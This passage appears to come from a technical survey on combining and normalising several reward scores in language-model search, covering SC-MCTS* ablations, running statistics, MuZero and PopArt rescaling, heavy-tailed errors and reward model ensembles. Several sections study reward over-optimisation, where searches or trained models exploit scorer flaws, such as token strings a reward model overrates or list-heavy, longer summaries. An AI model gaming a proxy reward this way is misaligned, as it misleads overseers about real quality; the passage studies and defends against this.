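The offset of 3.6 doesn't fully restore the order, since −30 still comes out slightly ahead of −18. Removing every reversal would take an offset of 6.5, the size of the drop at the boundary. An offset that large would give the region far more influence than the labels justify in this example. The quantile map avoids the reversal but sets how much the region counts regardless of the labels.

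The offset is probably the better choice if a few hundred labelled answers are available. Otherwise, the quantile map is safer, because a mistake about the clusters can't turn a high score into a low one.

### What the Blocksworld experiments show

Gao and colleagues tested the parts of SC-MCTS* by adding them one at a time. They used the Blocksworld problems that need six steps, in the hard setting, where the worked examples in the prompt come from problems of any length. Their percentages all match whole numbers of solved problems out of 152:

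| Part added | Accuracy | Problems solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with random numbers as scores | 55.92% | 85 | – |
| Divergence | 62.50% | 95 | +10 |
| Log-likelihood | 67.76% | 103 | +8 |
| Self-evaluation | 70.39% | 107 | +4 |
| Multi-RM method | 73.68% | 112 | +5 |
| Better exploration constant C | 78.95% | 120 | +8 |
| Changed backpropagation | 80.92% | 123 | +3 |

The first row is surprisingly high. Llama-3.1-70B, the model whose main result matches the final row, solved only 52 of these problems when it wrote out its reasoning in one pass. A search guided by random numbers solved 33 more. This may be partly because the search uses fixed rules to compute the blocks' positions after every move, while a model writing a plan in one pass has to track them itself.

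The total gain of 38 problems over random scores is too large to be chance, but the Multi-RM row alone is weak evidence. An exact paired test considers only the problems on which two versions differ, and computes how often coin tosses would split them at least as unevenly. In the best case, the method solved five new problems and lost none, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If it solved eight new problems and lost three, the p-value is 0.23. The paper gives only the totals, so we can't tell how many problems were gained and lost.

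Even if the gain is real, the regions may not have caused it. In the Multi-RM row, unlike the self-evaluation row, the program rescales the scores, may apply new weights, uses regions if a score has more than one, and updates the statistics as it runs. Gao and colleagues did not test plain z-scores, so the row can't show that regions improve on them.

Rescaling also changes how much the tree search explores. *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes that normalising can make a search exploit more than standard UCT does when it stretches nearly equal values. Here rescaling probably increased exploration instead, because z-scores usually differ by less than raw log-likelihoods, so an unchanged constant C gives less-visited moves a larger relative bonus. Improving C itself, in the next row, solved eight more problems, so extra exploration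 was useful. It could account for some or all of the five problems in the Multi-RM row.

The earlier rows are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If the program added raw scores before the Multi-RM step, log-likelihood would have dominated divergence in the sum. The gain of eight problems would then mostly reflect the difference between log-likelihood and divergence, not the effect of combining them. Gao and colleagues also suggest that scores with a more normal or half-normal distribution perform better, citing divergence, which did better than self-evaluation. But they added self-evaluation third, when fewer unsolved problems were left, and three scores are too few to establish such a rule.

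In the main results, the full system has a somewhat higher average accuracy over all problem lengths than the earlier system RAP. In the easy setting, the examples in the prompt need as many steps as the problem itself.

| Setting and model | One pass | RAP | SC-MCTS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, Llama-3-70B | 29.3% | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| Easy, Llama-3.1-70B | 34.4% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| Hard, Llama-3-70B | 31.0% | 54.9% | 58.5% |
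| Hard, Llama-3.1-70B | 27.3% | 57.0% | 58.6% |

SC-MCTS* leads RAP by between 1.7 and 3.6 percentage points. The first one-pass figure is doubtful, because for five of the six problem lengths the accuracies behind it are identical to those in the hard setting. On the 152 problems used to test the parts, RAP solved 119 with Llama-3.1-70B, four fewer than the full SC-MCTS* but seven more than SC-MCTS* with all three scores and the Multi-RM method. Without the better constant and the changed backpropagation, the normalised sum did worse than the system it was meant to improve on. The comparison isn't quite fair to SC-MCTS*, since RAP's original design also rewards moves that meet goal conditions, while Gao and colleagues deliberately left progress towards the goal out of their scores.

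The headline result is that SC-MCTS* beat OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, by 17.4% on average. This appears to be a relative gain. With four worked examples in its prompt, o1-mini averaged 51.7% in the easy setting and 49.7% in the hard one. SC-MCTS* with Llama-3.1-70B scored 8.6 and 9.0 percentage points higher, which are relative gains of 16.6% and 18.1%, or about 17.4% on average. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B, writing its answer in one pass, reached 58.5% and 59.2%, slightly beating SC-MCTS* in the hard setting.

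All the evidence comes from one planning task, and the reference solutions came from the same dataset as the test problems. This overlap matters little for the means and spreads, which don't use correct answers. It matters more if Gao and colleagues chose the boundaries, weights or exploration constant by trying them on the test problems.

Nobody appears to have replicated the Multi-RM result, and surveys of tree search describe simpler combinations. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) cites AlphaLLM, which sums a value estimate, a process reward and an outcome reward with fixed weights. Wei and colleagues explain that MCTSr values a solution by combining the lowest and the average of several ratings by the same model. Those ratings already share a scale, so they need no normalising.

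### What low correlations between scores imply

Gao and colleagues argue that their three scores are "ideal" for the Multi-RM method because the correlations between them are low, all below 0.15 in absolute value. This is partly reasonable, since overlapping scores can give one quality too much weight. But scores can also be uncorrelated because they have little to do with quality, as with the outputs of three random number generators.

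Suppose each score equals quality times a constant plus an error, and that the errors are independent of quality and of each other. If two scores have correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂ with quality, the correlation between them is

ρ₁₂ = ρ₁ · ρ₂

If this product is below 0.15 for every pair, at least one score in each pair has a correlation with quality below √0.15, or about 0.39. With three scores, at most one can therefore exceed that level. If one of them reached 0.8, the other two would have to be below 0.19.

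Weak scores can be worth adding. If three scores each have a correlation of 0.39 with quality and 0.15 with each other, the equally weighted sum of their z-scores has a correlation of 0.59 with quality. In a pool of 16 candidates, this raises the winner's expected quality from 0.68 with one score to 1.04 with all three, measured in standard deviations of candidate quality. Two better scores, each with a correlation of 0.7 with quality and 0.49 with each other, would have a combined correlation of 0.81 with quality, but a designer looking for low correlations between scores would reject them.

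The argument depends on the scores' errors being independent. Two accurate scores can be nearly uncorrelated if one tends to overrate the answers that the other underrates. If each score has a correlation of 0.7 with quality but only 0.15 with the other score, their errors must have a correlation of about −0.67. Such errors would be very useful because they would largely cancel when the scores were added, but Gao and colleagues present no evidence of them, and scores computed from the same language model seem more likely to share mistakes.

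The correlations may also differ between the whole dataset and a single problem, where the search chooses among candidates. If harder problems lower one score and raise another, the two can look unrelated over the whole dataset even though they rank each problem's candidates in almost the same way. Region normalisation also changes the correlations, because it removes differences between clusters.

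Blocksworld has a built-in way to check whether a plan reaches the goal, so Gao and colleagues could have directly measured each score's correlation with plan correctness. One could then use those three correlations to choose the weights and drop any score that doesn't help. The correlations between the scores aren't enough to justify those choices.

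## Updating the statistics while the search runs

Means and spreads from a calibration sample suit a search only if the search produces scores similar to those in the sample. Gao and colleagues expected the scores in SC-MCTS* to shift during reasoning, so their program updates a region's mean and spread each time a new value falls in that region. These updates can keep several scores in balance, but they also change the scale while the search is still comparing candidates.

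### Why the scores shift

Best-of-n avoids this problem within a single prompt. It draws all its answers from the same distribution, so the program can compute the statistics once, after the last sample. Beam search and MCTS choose which partial answers to extend, so their later candidates are continuations of high-scoring earlier ones. If a beam search keeps the best 4 of 32 candidates, those 4 average about 1.6 standard deviations above the pool's mean. The next pool's mean will be higher by roughly that amount if continuations score about the same as the partial answers they extend.

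*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) calculates the shift for a simple model of selection, which multiplies the probability of each output by exp(r/β), where r is the output's score and a smaller β means stronger selection. If the scores form two normal clusters, selection raises each cluster's mean by its variance divided by β and leaves its spread unchanged. It also changes each cluster's share of the outputs. In the earlier example, half the log-likelihoods are around −40 (spread 5) and half around −10 (spread 4). With β = 10, the cluster means rise to −37.5 and −8.4, and the upper cluster grows to 95% of the outputs. The overall mean goes from −25 to −9.8 and the overall spread from 15.7 to 7.5. A program still using the old statistics would give an average selected output a z-score of about +1, and log-likelihood would have only about half its intended weight.

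Scores also change with depth. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) trains a language model with a reward for each short segment of an answer. Normalising these rewards with one global mean and spread did not produce a good model, partly because it gave early segments strongly negative rewards. The paper instead fits functions that predict the mean and spread from a segment's position in the answer. In a tree, even nodes at the same depth can have different reward distributions. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) gives each partial answer its own distribution of rewards for the complete answers the model might write from it.

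The current problem may not resemble the problems used for calibration. Log-likelihoods from a sample of short Blocksworld plans are too high for a problem that needs twelve moves. SC-MCTS* may have a mismatch from the start, because its pseudocode calibrates on finished solutions, while the search scores each new node as the tree grows.

### Algorithm 3, line by line

Gao and colleagues call their update Algorithm 3. It stores a count n, a mean μ and a spread σ for each region of each score. When the search produces an output x, the program goes through the three scores and does the following for each:

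1. Find the region that x belongs to.
2. Compute the score, v.
3. Add 1 to the region's count n.
4. Compute the distance from the old mean, δ = v − μ.
5. Move the mean to μ + δ/n.
6. Compute the new sum of squared deviations, M₂ = (n − 1)σ² + δ(v − μ), where σ is the old spread and μ is now the new mean.
7. Set the spread to √(M₂/n).

Suppose a region has 100 values with a mean of −10 and a spread of 4, and the new value is −2. The count becomes 101, and δ, the new value minus the old mean, is 8. The new mean is −10 + 8/101 ≈ −9.92. M₂, the sum of squared deviations from the mean, becomes 100 × 16 + 8 × 7.92 ≈ 1,663.4, so the new spread is √(1,663.4/101) ≈ 4.06.

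The result is exactly what the program would get by storing all 101 values and starting again. The method goes back to a 1962 paper by B. P. Welford and avoids a rounding problem with computing variance as the average square minus the square of the average. For scores near 1,000 with a spread of 0.01, this formula subtracts two numbers near 1,000,000 to find a difference of 0.0001. Single-precision arithmetic can't represent such a small difference between numbers that large.

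In beam search, many scores arrive at once, so it is simpler to merge whole groups. *DCPO* (2025), a training method, gives the formulas for groups of equal size. If i − 1 groups have a combined mean μ_old and spread σ_old, and a new group has μ_new and σ_new, then

μ_total = (μ_new + (i − 1) μ_old) / i

σ²_total = (σ²_new + (i − 1) σ²_old + ((i − 1)/i)(μ_old − μ_new)²) / i

The last term matters when scores drift. For example, two equally sized groups with means of −10 and −6, each with a spread of 4, have a combined spread of 4.47. The drift increases the measured spread, even though the candidates within each group differ no more than before.

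Algorithm 3 gives every value the same weight, however old it is. If the calibration sample has 1,000 values averaging −10 and the search adds 50 averaging −6, the mean only rises to −9.81. The larger the calibration sample, the less the update changes the statistics. Gao and colleagues don't report the size of their calibration sample or explain whether the updated statistics carry over to the next problem. If so, the order of the problems can affect the answers.

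A single outlier can still matter. If the new value in the worked example were −60 instead of −2, the spread would rise from 4 to 6.35, and that one garbled output would reduce the weight of log-likelihood by 37% for every later candidate.

### Exponential moving averages

An exponential moving average gives recent values more weight. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) tracks the mean μ and the average square ν of a stream of values v:

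μ ← (1 − β) μ + β v

ν ← (1 − β) ν + β v²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

Here β is the weight of the newest value, not the selection strength in *Sample, Don't Search*. Setting β to 1/n, so that it shrinks as values arrive, gives the same result as Algorithm 3. In the worked example, a constant β of 0.01 gives almost the same update as before, with a mean of −9.92 and a spread of 4.06. A constant β of 0.1 moves the mean to −9.2 and the spread to 4.49.

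The difference grows if the scores stay at a new level. Suppose the mean of 100 old values is −10 and the next 50 values average −4:

| Method | Estimated mean after 50 new values | Steady-state precision, in equally weighted values |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 3 | −8.0 | All values so far |
| Moving average, β = 0.01 | −7.6 | 199 |
| Moving average, β = 0.1 | −4.0 | 19 |

The fast average has caught up, but its estimate of the spread has a typical error of about 16% even when nothing is changing. A simple compromise is to stop increasing n in Algorithm 3 once it reaches, say, 100. From then on, the algorithm is a moving average with β = 0.01.

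The result also depends on whether the program normalises a value before or after adding it to the statistics. If it adds the value first, the value pulls the mean towards itself and widens the spread. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the normalised value then can't exceed √((1 − β)/β), which is 3 for β = 0.1. For a plain running average the limit is √(n − 1), so the fifth value in a region can never score above 2. The limit protects a neural network from sudden large updates, but in a search it can keep an excellent early candidate from standing out. The pseudocode of SC-MCTS* doesn't specify which step comes first.

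### Old and new values in one tree

When SC-MCTS* creates a node, it normalises the node's score and stores the result. The pseudocode never recalculates the stored value when the statistics change, so the tree ends up with values on different scales.

Suppose the mean is −10 and the spread is 4 when the search finds node A, which has a raw score of −6. The search stores a normalised score of +1 for A. Later, when the mean is −6 and the spread is 3, it finds node B, which has a raw score of −4.5, and stores +0.5. The search now ranks A above B, although B has the higher raw score. Normalising both with the current statistics would give A a score of 0 and B a score of +0.5.

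The same error can occur along a path during backpropagation, because this step rewards rises in value from one node to the next. If B is a child of A, the raw score rises by 1.5 from A to B, but the stored value falls by 0.5, so the path gets a penalty of 0.05 instead of credit.

In this example of a large drift, the 100 calibration values average −10 and the new values average −4. Algorithm 3 needs 200 new values to move the mean to −6, and the ten iterations of SC-MCTS* may not produce that many. A moving average with β = 0.1 needs only 11. The fault is probably small in SC-MCTS* if its calibration sample was large, and serious in a long search whose statistics change quickly.

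The same output also gets a different score depending on when the search finds it. SC-MCTS* updates the statistics after each new child, so even siblings are scored on different scales. Suppose a region has only four values so far, with a mean of −10 and a spread of 4, and a node gets three children with identical raw scores of −6. If the program normalises before updating, the children get +1.00, +0.82 and +0.71. The search then picks the first child only because it came first. With 100 earlier values, the second child would get +0.99 and the fault would hardly matter. Dividing a score into regions makes small counts more likely.

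When the search combines several scores, a change in the spread of one can also reverse the ranking of two unchanged outputs, as happened when an extra candidate widened the range of one score.

### How recentring hides a climbing proxy

If the program keeps updating the mean to match recent candidates, the z-scores stay in the usual range even if the raw scores rise far above any in the calibration sample.

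The table shows an invented beam search with 32 candidates per step. The calibration sample has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and selection raises the pool's mean by 1 at each step:

| Step | Pool mean | Best raw score | Best z-score, current pool | Best z-score, calibration sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 |

The z-scores for the current pool stay at 2.1, so they don't show that by step 5 the search is choosing among outputs unlike any in the calibration sample. Nobody has checked whether the score still tracks quality for such outputs. The candidates may be better, or the search may have found a flaw in the scorer, as probably happened with the GSM8K verifier with more than 400 solutions.

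Recentring leaves the winner of each pool unchanged, so it doesn't cause the climb, but it removes the warning and changes the raw score needed to meet any fixed threshold. If the program stops at a z-score of +2, it needs a raw score of 2 at step 1 and 6 at step 5, so an answer good enough to end the search at step 1 may not end it at step 5.

### MuZero keeps raw values and rescales when it reads them

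DeepMind's MuZero learns to play board games and Atari video games by searching with a learned model of the game. Its search rule, like UCT, needs values on a known scale, but Atari scores have no common limits. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) rejects scaling by the highest possible score in each game because this requires prior knowledge of the game.

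Instead, each edge of the tree stores the plain average Q of the raw returns found through it. When the search reaches a node and must choose a move, it calculates

Q_norm = (Q − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

where the minimum and maximum cover all the values in the tree so far. It doesn't store the result. Every move at a node therefore gets the same scale at the moment of comparison, so a move's value can't be out of date just because the range has changed.

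MuZero scales values by their range, so a new extreme value still makes the search explore more. If the range grows from 20 to 100, every scaled gap between values shrinks to a fifth of its size. But the order of the values stays the same, since MuZero has only one score.

The opposite problem occurs when the range is tiny, because scaling then exaggerates small differences. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) gives the example of a tree whose values all lie between 0 and 0.0001. Plain scaling turns values of 0.00001 and 0.00005 into 0.1 and 0.5. EfficientZero, a later version that learns from much less play, limits this by setting a minimum of 0.01 on the range, so the same values become 0.001 and 0.005. *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* suggests taking the minimum and maximum from individual rewards instead of averages, which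 widens the range because individual rewards vary more.

A search can also rescale the exploration bonus instead of the values. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search rule, discovered with language models, that multiplies the bonus by the game's range of payoffs, which leads to the same choice as dividing the values by that range. The rule of Schmöcker and colleagues works on the same principle, setting C from the spread of the values currently in the tree. Neither rule balances several scores against each other, because both start from a single value per node.

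For a search with several scores, the MuZero approach needs one raw average per score at each node. This is enough for plain z-scores, because the average of several z-scores equals the z-score of the average raw value. Region normalisation and the log-sigmoid aren't linear, so for those the program has to keep every raw value and recalculate the averages. For a tree of a few hundred nodes, this takes far less time than running the language model.

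### PopArt corrects a network that has learned the old scale

Storing raw scores doesn't help if a neural network has learned to predict normalised ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues designed PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets") for this case.

The network's last layer gives a normalised prediction, w·h + b, where h is the output of the earlier layers. The actual prediction is σ(w·h + b) + μ. When the statistics change to μ′ and σ′, PopArt immediately changes the last layer as well:

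w′ = (σ/σ′) w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′) / σ′

Suppose w·h is 0.6 and b is 0.4, so the normalised prediction is 1. With a mean of −10 and a spread of 4, the actual prediction is −6. If the mean changes to −6 and the spread to 3, the unchanged network would predict −3 for the same input. PopArt changes w·h to 0.8 and b to −0.8, so the normalised prediction becomes 0 and the actual prediction stays at −6.

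Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this correction separately from the rescaling. They trained a small network to convert binary numbers from 0 to 1,023 into decimal values, but made every thousandth example 65,535. They compared training without normalisation, with updated normalisation only, and with the full PopArt method, over 50 repetitions. Updated normalisation made learning faster, but errors on the smaller numbers rose sharply after each huge example because the new statistics had changed the network's predictions for them. PopArt did much better, and it worked best when the statistics were updated far faster, at a β of about 0.3 compared with 0.0001 for normalisation alone.

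PopArt was also tested on 57 Atari games, where earlier systems had clipped every reward to between −1 and +1. With clipping, eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is worth no more than eating a pellet. An agent that used PopArt instead of clipping learned to hunt ghosts. Across the 57 games, PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32, but substantially worse on some.

The benefit was much larger when one agent had to learn all the games. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, kept a separate mean and spread for each game, because games with large scores otherwise dominate the training. The table gives the agent's median score over the 57 games as a percentage of human performance, starting from random positions:

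| Rewards | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Original | 0.3% | 107.0% |

This is strong evidence that mismatched scales can ruin training. It doesn't show that updated statistics are better than fixed ones measured separately for each game, because Hessel and colleagues didn't compare them. They argue that fixed statistics wouldn't work because rewards grow as the agent improves. A search with a frozen reward model has no network for PopArt to correct unless it also trains a value network.

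### Rules for a search with several scores

The case for updating the statistics during a language-model search is still weak. Gao and colleagues added the online update together with the rest of the Multi-RM method, so their results don't isolate its effect. In the closest recent work, an audio-video study, Jung and colleagues adjust each score's divisor with 50 small optimisation steps each time their program generates candidates. This method performed about as well as fixed z-scores. No published experiment on language models seems to compare fixed and updated statistics with everything else unchanged.

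The faults do suggest some rules, which rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Rule | Fault it prevents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Store raw scores and normalise when reading them | Old and new values on different scales | MuZero does this. The binary-number experiment shows the harm from a similar fault in a network |
| Set a minimum spread | Trivial gaps deciding the choice | EfficientZero does this, with an arithmetic example as the reason |
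| Freeze the statistics within each comparison | Identical candidates getting different scores | Reasoning only |
| Keep the calibration statistics as an alarm | A climbing proxy that looks normal | Reasoning only |

The program can keep the statistics fixed for longer than one comparison. In beam search, it can score all the candidates at a step before updating the statistics. In MCTS, it can hold them fixed while it walks down the tree, then update them before the next iteration. But one candidate can still beat another in one iteration and lose to it in the next unless the statistics stay fixed for the whole problem.

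*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) takes the reward scale from the first training episode and keeps it fixed for the rest of the run. One unusual episode could set a bad scale. A search can reduce that risk by combining a few unselected answers to the current prompt with the pooled within-prompt spread from earlier prompts. Most searches of a few dozen steps should probably fix the statistics for each problem and update them between problems. If the spread among current candidates is less than half or more than twice the fixed value, it is worth recalculating, as long as the program then applies the new spread to every stored raw score.

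The search must not influence the alarm's baseline, so the program should never update that baseline with search results. The program can subtract the average raw score of unselected answers to the same prompt from each answer's raw score, then compare the result with differences calculated the same way in the calibration sample. For partial answers, the baseline should come from partial answers at the same depth.

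Some high scores are normal in a large pool. If 1,000 calibration outputs and 100 new candidates come from the same distribution, whatever its shape, an average of only 0.1 new candidates will beat the highest calibration score. The chance that at least one does is 9%, so one is not very surprising. Five would be a clear sign that the score distribution has shifted, unless those candidates are near copies of each other. If a verifier's scores can't exceed 1, the program can instead compare the share of new candidates scoring above 0.99 with the share in the calibration sample.

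Better answers and answers that exploit the scorer can both set off an alarm, so when it goes off, someone has to check a sample of the high-scoring outputs against gold reward.

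## Dealing with errors that rescaling leaves in place

Rescaling changes how much each score counts but doesn't correct any score's mistakes. A z-scored proxy still has extreme values, overrates the same answers as similarly trained proxies, and misses the same qualities. Each problem has a partial remedy, but some remedies have much stronger evidence than others.

### Heavy tails

Z-scoring subtracts one number and divides by another, so it leaves the shape of a distribution unchanged. Two scores can both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and still behave very differently in a large pool. The table compares a normal score with one that follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has many more extreme values. Both have a standard deviation of 1:

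| How rare the value is | Normal | Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.28 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 2.62 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 5.90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 12.8 |

In a pool of ten, the normal score usually has a higher maximum than the Student-t score. In a pool of 10,000, the highest normal score is typically a little under 4 and the highest Student-t score above 14. A search that adds the two will then select a candidate with an extreme Student-t score almost regardless of its normal score, even though the share formula assigns half of the variance to each.

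This is good if the extreme scores belong to exceptional answers and bad if they are errors. Suppose a candidate's total is its true quality, which is normal with a standard deviation of 1, plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. The quality we should expect from a given total depends on the shape of the error:

| Total score | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, Student-t errors |
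|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

A higher total always means a better candidate on average if the errors are normal, but with Student-t errors, expected quality peaks at a total of about 3. A total of 10 almost certainly comes from a large error, because an error of 10 is rare but a quality of even 6 is far rarer. A wide search therefore selects a nearly average candidate with a total of 10 over good ones with totals around 3.

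A quick check for heavy tails is to measure how far the 1-in-10 and 1-in-1,000 values of each score lie above the median, then divide the larger distance by the smaller. This needs several thousand reference outputs for each score. The ratio is 2.4 for a normal distribution and 6.2 for the Student-t distribution in the table. Only high scores help an output win a search, so the long lower tail of log-likelihood is a smaller worry.

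### When extreme errors cancel the benefit of selection

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove several theorems about this effect. They write the proxy as U = X + V, where V is true quality and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

In other words, the chance of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The Student-t distribution meets this definition, but the normal distribution doesn't.

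The theorem closest to a search considers a program that keeps only outputs whose proxy score reaches a threshold t. As t rises, the average quality of the outputs it keeps, E[V | X + V ≥ t], returns to E[V], the average before any selection. The search then gains nothing, however high the scores are. The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The error and the quality are independent, and the quality has a finite mean.
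- The error is subexponential, a slightly stricter condition than being heavy-tailed. When two such errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible for it.
- The tail of the quality is sufficiently lighter than that of the error. Formally, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) must go to zero for some p above 1.

Under these assumptions, an output that passes a high threshold most likely has one huge error and ordinary quality. A companion theorem shows that if the error's tail is instead light enough, as with a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as the threshold goes up.

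"Catastrophic" here means that the search loses all of its gain over random sampling. Its answers would be worse than those from random sampling only if the errors depended on answer quality.

Engineers often penalise a model during training for its KL divergence from the original model, which measures, in nats, how far its outputs have moved. In another theorem, Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy is heavy-tailed, some model has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. With the Student-t errors again, a model that produces errors above 10,000 standard deviations once in every thousand outputs raises the average error by about 15 standard deviations. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for picking the better of two samples.

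A search that only samples from the original model can't exploit this loophole, because such an error has about a 2 in 10 trillion chance under the original distribution. But the theorem shows that a low KL divergence doesn't by itself prove that a proxy is safe to maximise.

The independence assumption is the weak point of the reassuring results. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet selection still fails. Only mediocre answers, with a quality between −1 and 1, have any error, and that error has a variance of 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers. (The paper gives the limiting quality as 0. It should be 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors to pass the threshold, but either way quality stops improving.)

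They also measured the tails of two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but the evidence was ambiguous on 30,000 strings of random tokens. They then searched directly for token strings that Starling overrates. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model would almost never write it. A model that used this string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, and its KL divergence from the chat model would be 13 nats. Best-of-n could choose among more than a million samples at the same divergence.

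These measurements were made in 2024 on models that are now old, and they cover the whole score, not the error alone. They suggest that heavy tails were not the main cause of over-optimisation in ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues instead suspect dependence between error and quality. A designer who combines a reward model with other kinds of score still has to check the tail of each one.

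### What a cap costs

The usual remedy for a heavy tail is a bounded transform, such as clipping, quantiles or a sigmoid. The log-sigmoid is bounded only above, but that is the side a search exploits. The program has to transform each score before adding them, because transforming the total either leaves the winner unchanged or creates ties.

Suppose a search over 10,000 candidates adds two scores: a verifier's score, which is normally distributed and tracks quality, and a preference score, which has the Student-t shape and is pure error. The winner averages only about 0.3 on the verifier's score, because the preference score almost entirely determines which candidate wins. Capping the preference score at 3 leaves about 70 candidates tied at the cap. The verifier's score then determines which of them ranks highest, and the winner averages at least 2.4 on that score.

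Capping a score discards useful information if the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues use the example of a program that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a program with clipped rewards is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. In a search, a capped score gives a superb answer the same value as a very good one.

Bounding is still a standard defence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists it as one way to limit the extent to which strong optimisation turns small flaws in a proxy into systematic exploitation. The training results of Fu and colleagues also support bounding, since a plain sigmoid prevented a collapse that z-scoring did not. But a cap limits only the size of an error, so it doesn't help when a proxy gives thousands of bad answers a score just below the cap.

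### Ensembles of reward models

One way to catch such answers is to ask several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R_1, …, R_k of an ensemble:

- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the scores.
- **Variance-penalised:** the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

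Suppose five reward models give answer A scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and answer B scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.2. B has the higher mean, 1.2 against 1.0, only because of one model's score of 5.2. A has the higher minimum, 0.9 against 0.1. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean, with λ = 0.5, also favours A, which scores 1.0 against about −0.8 for B, because B's scores have a variance of about 4.

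The variance is in squared units, so the right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 but the penalty by 100. The program should therefore rescale the scores before anyone chooses λ.

To measure over-optimisation, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the gold reward. They used it to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models on the labels. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order of the data.

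The experiments used best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples per prompt. With the worst-case and variance-penalised rules, gold reward never fell as n grew. The plain mean over-optimised only when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with higher gold reward than the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70%). These percentages depend on the arbitrary zero point of the gold model's scores, so they are weaker evidence than the fact that gold reward never fell under the first two rules. Four or five ensemble members were enough, and most reasonable values of λ worked well.

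In training, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation, but removing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Disagreement among ensemble members explains this difference. The variance between members grew about two and a half times when the model trained on the mean with noisy labels, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty.

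### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members differ. If each of k members has an error with a variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then the error in their mean has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging the scores of five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.2 times that of a single model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the figure is 0.84, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.8. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules also fail to correct errors that the models share. If all five models overrate an answer by 4 points, its lowest score is 4 points too high and the variance across its scores is normal.

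In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differ only in the final training on preferences. Pretraining is the initial training on a huge body of text. They pretrained T5, an older family of language models, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

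All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on pairs of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with separate pretraining picked different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. When one model chose the winner, models that shared its pretraining also tended to overrate that answer, while models with separate pretraining scored it much lower. The gap didn't shrink with larger reward models.

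Separate pretraining also made better ensembles. On the summaries, the table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the best-of-n answer to an unselected one:

| Scorer (3 billion parameters per model) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared pretraining, mean | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining, mean | 90.0% |

With PaLM 2 as an independent judge, the ensembles also did better than single models, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on chat answers. Averaging the scores usually worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them, and taking the lowest score generally worked less well.

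Eisenstein and colleagues found that models trained on the ensemble's score learned habits that every member rewarded. In the chat data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. The share rose to roughly 50% after training on the ensemble's score, and also after training on the individual scores of three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

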